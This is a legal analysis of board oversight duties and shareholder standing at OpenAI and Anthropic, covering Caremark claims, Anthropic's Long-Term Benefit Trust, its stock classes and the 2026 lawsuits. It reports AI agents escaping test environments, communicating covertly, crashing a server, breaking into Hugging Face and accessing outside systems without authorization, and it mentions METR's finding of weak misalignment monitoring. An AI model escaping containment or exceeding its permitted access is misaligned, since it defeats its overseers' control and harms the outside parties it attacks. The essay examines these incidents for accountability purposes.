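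Under Section 367, other investors can bring a balancing claim only if they own at least 2 percent of OpenAI's shares, which is worth about $17 billion at the company's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Microsoft owns far more than that, but a large commercial investor has little reason to complain that the board cared too much about money. If a Caremark claim falls outside Section 367, an employee with a few shares could bring one.

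A listing would cut the threshold from the current $17 billion of stock to $2 million. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. Days later, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company. In September, OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026), but it could still list in 2027.

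Any stockholder would have difficulty showing demand futility, because at least five of the nine directors would have to be unable to judge the case fairly. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the bank chiefs David Vélez and Robin Vince were appointed in July 2026. They are therefore not responsible for earlier failures, but both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and director Adam D'Angelo own stakes in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and that Taylor runs a company that is an OpenAI business partner. Five directors therefore have outside ties, but doing business with OpenAI does not by itself make a director beholden to anyone accused of wrongdoing.

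The attorneys general own no stock, so they cannot bring a Caremark claim for OpenAI Group, but they can act through charity law. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She could sue the Foundation's directors if the SSC knowingly let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or if the board kept OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission. Such a suit would resemble a Caremark claim, but she would bring it for the public and against the Foundation's directors instead of OpenAI Group's.

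California has similar authority over charities that operate there, and it can enforce its agreement with OpenAI in San Francisco's Superior Court. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, and senior staff of OpenAI Group must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to ask the court for a remedy.

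Donors usually cannot sue over how a charity behaves unless they kept some right to enforce the terms of their gift. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, nonetheless sued OpenAI and Altman. The suit ended in a jury verdict in May 2026 and did not undo the restructuring. OpenAI's directors testified under oath about how they oversee safety, and their testimony may be useful to other plaintiffs.

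Members of the public have no fiduciary claim here either, even though the mission is for their benefit.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test of the oversight duty at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain assembled the earlier warnings, mostly from the company's own disclosures. On May 12, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began to communicate on an internal message board. A team noticed this that month but did not understand its significance. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations on July 7.

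OpenAI has monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack. It later conceded that earlier signals could have prevented the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). In late May, it had seen models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation continue.

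A stockholder could first claim that the board had no system for overseeing safety. Kolter's testimony in Musk's case is a serious obstacle to that claim. He testified that the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. Blue Bell's board had no comparable committee. But Kolter testified on May 12, the day the agents began using the message board, so he could not have been describing how the committee handled these warnings.

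The plaintiff would have a stronger argument that the SSC monitored only releases, while this danger arose in internal testing. The committee's authority covers "model development and deployment", which plainly includes testing. If its minutes contain no discussion of testing, the case starts to look like *Marchand*. But a court would more likely see a gap in a working system, which is not bad faith.

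The other kind of Caremark claim is that directors ignored red flags. The warnings of May, June and July were serious, but the public record shows only that employees knew of them. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier containment failures. Altman is the only director who also works in management, so a plaintiff would look first for evidence that the warnings reached him. A request for board materials under Section 220 might show what the directors were told. If they received the June 27 finding and let testing continue without discussion, the claim would be strong. If they received nothing, this claim would fail, but the argument that they had no monitoring system would be stronger.

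The directors have known of the danger since at least July 21, when OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation, and it later paused some training and evaluation work and promised new safeguards. Directors who respond to a warning, even imperfectly, are not ignoring it. But if OpenAI's directors let the response lapse and a similar attack followed, their conduct would be comparable to that of Boeing's board after the first crash.

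Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, also warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control of AI "in the very near term", and said that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce it enough. His fellow directors can hardly say that nobody raised the danger. But his forecast about the whole industry is closer to the housing-market warnings in *Citigroup* than to a report that a particular safeguard has failed.

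A plaintiff would also want to show that OpenAI broke a law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including for loss of control. The break-in is harder to fit under SB 53. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework applies to models used internally, but the framework it wrote in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 mostly covers models it releases. Careless internal testing may therefore have violated only the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

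### The November 2026 suits

Two suits followed the break-in, and neither relies on directors' duties. On November 12, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies have no realistic plan to stop their models from causing harm. Tyler Whitmer, who helped write Not For Private Gain's reports, is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

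The nonprofits are suing as outsiders, so they could not bring a fiduciary claim. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and does not require a plaintiff to own stock. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this condition by diverting staff and resources to counter the practice it is challenging. These plaintiffs therefore plausibly have standing. They can obtain an injunction but not damages.

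California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued four days later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the same unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, which lets the state ask a court to end a danger to the public. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

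Bonta could have brought a charity-law claim, but he had good reasons to start with unfair-competition and nuisance law. To show that the Foundation's directors breached their duties, he would need evidence of what they knew, and he says OpenAI has given him little beyond public material in response to his subpoenas. Delaware law would govern those duties even in a California court. Unfair-competition and nuisance law let him focus on what OpenAI did, and he can seek civil penalties directly from OpenAI Group without treating it as a charity.

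Bonta's choice makes the Foundation a defendant alongside OpenAI Group, whereas in a charity-law case he would be protecting it from its own directors. No director is named, and any penalty the Foundation pays would come from money meant for charity. Any penalty OpenAI Group pays would be a loss to the company, which a stockholder could later try to recover from the directors. Bonta's lawyers may also obtain the records such a stockholder would need, including any that show whether the June 27 finding reached the board.

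## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board and a newly listed stock

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, but a private trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), protects its mission by electing most of its directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Stockholders now need a stake of $2 million to enforce the balancing requirement, down from billions of dollars before the listing. The listing gave much less help to anyone who wants to sue over the company's safety record from before the listing.

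### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 because it thought corporate law makes directors answer only to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Public benefit corporation status lets a board consider other people's interests but gives it little incentive to do so. The trust is meant to supply that incentive as "a different kind of stockholder". It holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors, a share that was to grow over time to a majority. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme risks, for instance by making sure executives have reason to test new models carefully rather than rush them to market.

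Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the trust's design as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust is a "purpose trust", which has a goal instead of beneficiaries, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. Its goal, like Anthropic's own, is to combine profit with the responsible development of AI and the interests of those the company affects.

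The trust has seats for five voting trustees. Anthropic chose the first five, and trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees own no Anthropic stock and are independent of its managers and investors. As of October, they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The move may have been proper, but a trustee who might want such a job has a financial reason to stay on good terms with management.

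Anthropic must notify the trustees in advance of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees can also request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential information. Neither example is a safety incident, so the trustees may hear of a safety incident only if they ask or managers choose to tell them.

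Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can block important decisions. It would probably have to do so through the directors it elects. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic told investors that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

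### What trustees owe and what directors owe

The trustees' duties come from the trust agreement, which requires them to use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit against its mission responsibly. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Anthropic had not published the agreement when loops wrote in early October, so outsiders could not tell what stake or holding period was required. The company's enforcement power is a little circular, because its board would decide whether to use it and the trustees choose most of the board.

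Members of the public cannot enforce Anthropic's trust. Delaware's attorney general can act for the beneficiaries of the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity, but she probably has no similar role at Anthropic, because its lawyers relied on a Delaware statute for noncharitable purpose trusts.

The directors whom the trust elects owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, like the other directors. They can lose their seats if they displease the trustees, but they do not represent the trust on the board. The trustees do not have the directors' oversight duty. If an employee warned only the trustees about a dangerous model and the trustees did nothing, they might have breached the trust agreement, but the directors would not have ignored a red flag. A Caremark claim would become possible once the trustees passed the warning to the board.

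Anthropic's directors are subject to the ordinary balancing requirement, so they may weigh profit in a safety decision, while OpenAI's charter forbids its directors from doing so. If Anthropic's directors release a risky model after an informed discussion of its dangers and revenue, the safe harbor should protect them. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic also has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

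### Five classes of stock

Anthropic reorganized its stock for the offering, after asking stockholders to approve voting control for the founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26, sets out the new classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
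|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
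| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F vote fills the board seats that the trust does not. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' company votes the Class F share by majority, so any four of the seven founders can direct it, Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If most of them cannot agree, the share follows the Class A vote. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The Class T share does not expire.

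The rules for overriding the trust have changed as well. The original design included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier LessWrong post, found two ways to do this in the charter of the time. One required separate approval from the founders, half of the Series A preferred stock and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85 percent of all votes, excluding the trust's. In the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no such override but supposed that one survived in the unpublished trust agreement.

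Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, under the structure in the registration statement, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E stock presumably exists partly for such votes. If Mowshowitz is right, power over the trust has shifted from investors toward the company's leaders and employees.

### Standing after the listing

Anthropic was worth $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round, so a balancing plaintiff then needed 2 percent of the stock, or more than $19 billion. Since the listing, $2 million of stock has been enough. Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share, so $2 million was about 24,100 shares. At $100 a share, it would be 20,000. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. At the offering price, those would be worth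 $1.4 trillion, and 2 percent of them would be worth $28 billion.

Many pension funds that buy large listed stocks will hold more than $2 million of Anthropic stock, so a lawyer who is unsure whether Section 367 covers Caremark claims can recruit a client who meets its threshold. The question therefore matters much less at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

The trust may not meet Section 367's ownership threshold. It owns one share out of about 17 billion, and a share with no economic rights presumably has almost no market value. Read literally, Section 367 would stop the trust from suing alone to enforce Anthropic's balancing, even though the trust exists to protect it. The OpenAI Foundation, with its 26 percent stake, easily clears the threshold. The trustees could sue together with other stockholders, or bring a Caremark claim if the threshold does not apply to such claims. In practice, they would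 find it easier to replace the directors.

Section 327 is a different obstacle for most of Anthropic's new stockholders. It bars people who first bought in the offering from bringing a derivative suit over what the directors did or ignored in July 2026, because they did not own stock then. They can sue over later failures. If the registration statement misled them, federal securities law gives them a claim for their own losses, but that is not an oversight claim.

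Only people who held shares at the time and have kept them can sue over what happened in July. They include the founders, who would be suing themselves or their colleagues, and partners such as Amazon and Google, which have business with Anthropic to protect. An early investor or a former employee with 24,100 shares is also a possible plaintiff. Public stockholders have good reason to value the right to sue over future failures, because Anthropic has warned that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

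### Demand futility with directors the trust chose

Anthropic's board had six directors and one empty seat in early October, according to loops. With six directors, a plaintiff must show that three could not fairly decide whether to sue. Chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei are siblings. If Dario faced a substantial likelihood of liability, a court would probably doubt that Daniela could decide impartially, and the plaintiff would need only one director besides the siblings. If the trust fills the empty seat, the plaintiff would need two.

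A plaintiff would struggle to find outside directors who are beholden to the founders. Anthropic's preferred stockholders chose Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Those three owe their seats to trustees who own no stock, so it is hard to argue that they fear the founders. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles board nominations, which Nasdaq allows because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Her seat on that committee is poor governance, but it does not make Hastings beholden to her.

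The plaintiff would probably have to show that some of the independent directors were likely to be liable. Liddell and Narasimhan face the most risk, because they make up the board's safety and risk committee. The committee makes it hard to claim that Anthropic's board has no oversight system. But safety warnings presumably go to the committee first, and a member who read one and ignored it would face more legal risk than a director who never saw it.

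### The July incidents and METR's review

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In a December story about both companies, Reuters described AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. It also reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. The four nonprofits that sued OpenAI in November named Anthropic too.

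The incidents are good evidence that Anthropic's containment failed but weak evidence against its directors, because a company can lose control of a test without its board having ignored anything. A stockholder would need minutes showing that the board never discussed containment, or a report that reached directors before July 30 and drew no response. It would also matter whether the safety and risk committee was already meeting by then. Anthropic's disclosure of the incidents helps the directors a little, since information was at least moving upward, but they cannot claim ignorance if something similar happens again. A finding by the Commission that Anthropic broke the AI Act would help a plaintiff more than the incidents do.

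The directors also cannot easily deny that safety is "mission critical", the phrase the court used about Blue Bell's ice cream. The registration statement, which federal law required a majority of them to sign, includes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised more specific concerns in October 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring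 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review is closer to a red flag than Christiano's forecast about the whole industry, because it concerns particular safeguards at one company. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited abilities, it could rise with each stronger model, and a board that approved one without asking about monitoring would find that decision hard to defend. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and was not reporting a crime. A director who read the review in October and made no immediate changes exercised, at worst, debatable judgment.

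A plaintiff might try to tie the review to SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That argument would be hard to make because METR agreed with the conclusion.

The board will probably receive more warnings of this kind. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will keep such embedded evaluators but will slow its frontier work only if the rest of the industry does too. If the evaluators send the board a specific finding, a later plaintiff will be able to prove when the directors learned of the problem.

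Even a plaintiff with strong evidence would struggle to show large losses so far. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on November 20 and that the underwriters exercised their full option to buy extra shares. The company had therefore sold about $92 billion of new stock less than four months after disclosing the incidents.

### Criticism of the trust

Some critics think the trust is too easy to override. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reviews the old charter and concludes that all the worries behind an earlier post, which asked whether the trust was powerless, remain in some form. Anthropic defended the trust as an experiment that few people would get right the first time, and said the majority needed to change it would grow as the trust gained power.

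That defense fits the new arrangement less well, because the trust is supposed to check the people who run the company, and the founders now seem to need only the employees' support to overrule it. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Requiring employees' votes is a better safeguard than that assurance, but employees who own stock may also want the company to move quickly. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees serving in October had made a career in AI safety research, though the first group of trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

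Overriding the trust would not release the directors from their duties. KSL reports that the directors must follow Anthropic's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquires the Class T stock. Stockholders could still sue them for bad-faith oversight.

Fried and Reiter (2026) make nearly the opposite complaint, that guardians who don't answer to investors endanger the company. A trustee who owns no stock loses nothing if an overcautious board lets a rival take the market, and investors, who do lose money, cannot vote the trustee out. Fried and Reiter still prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

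The October registration statement weakens that comparison. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so outside investors cannot win even a simple majority if the founders oppose them. If the founders and employees have replaced investors as the people who can overrule the trust, investors must rely on the founders' own financial interest in the share price. That interest may be enough for now, but it will shrink as the founders give their stock away.

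The trustees have less freedom than Fried and Reiter's argument might suggest, because they can only choose directors, and those directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests. But the safe harbor would make that duty hard for investors to enforce in court. A Caremark claim wouldn't help investors who think directors took a danger too seriously, because it applies to directors who ignored one.
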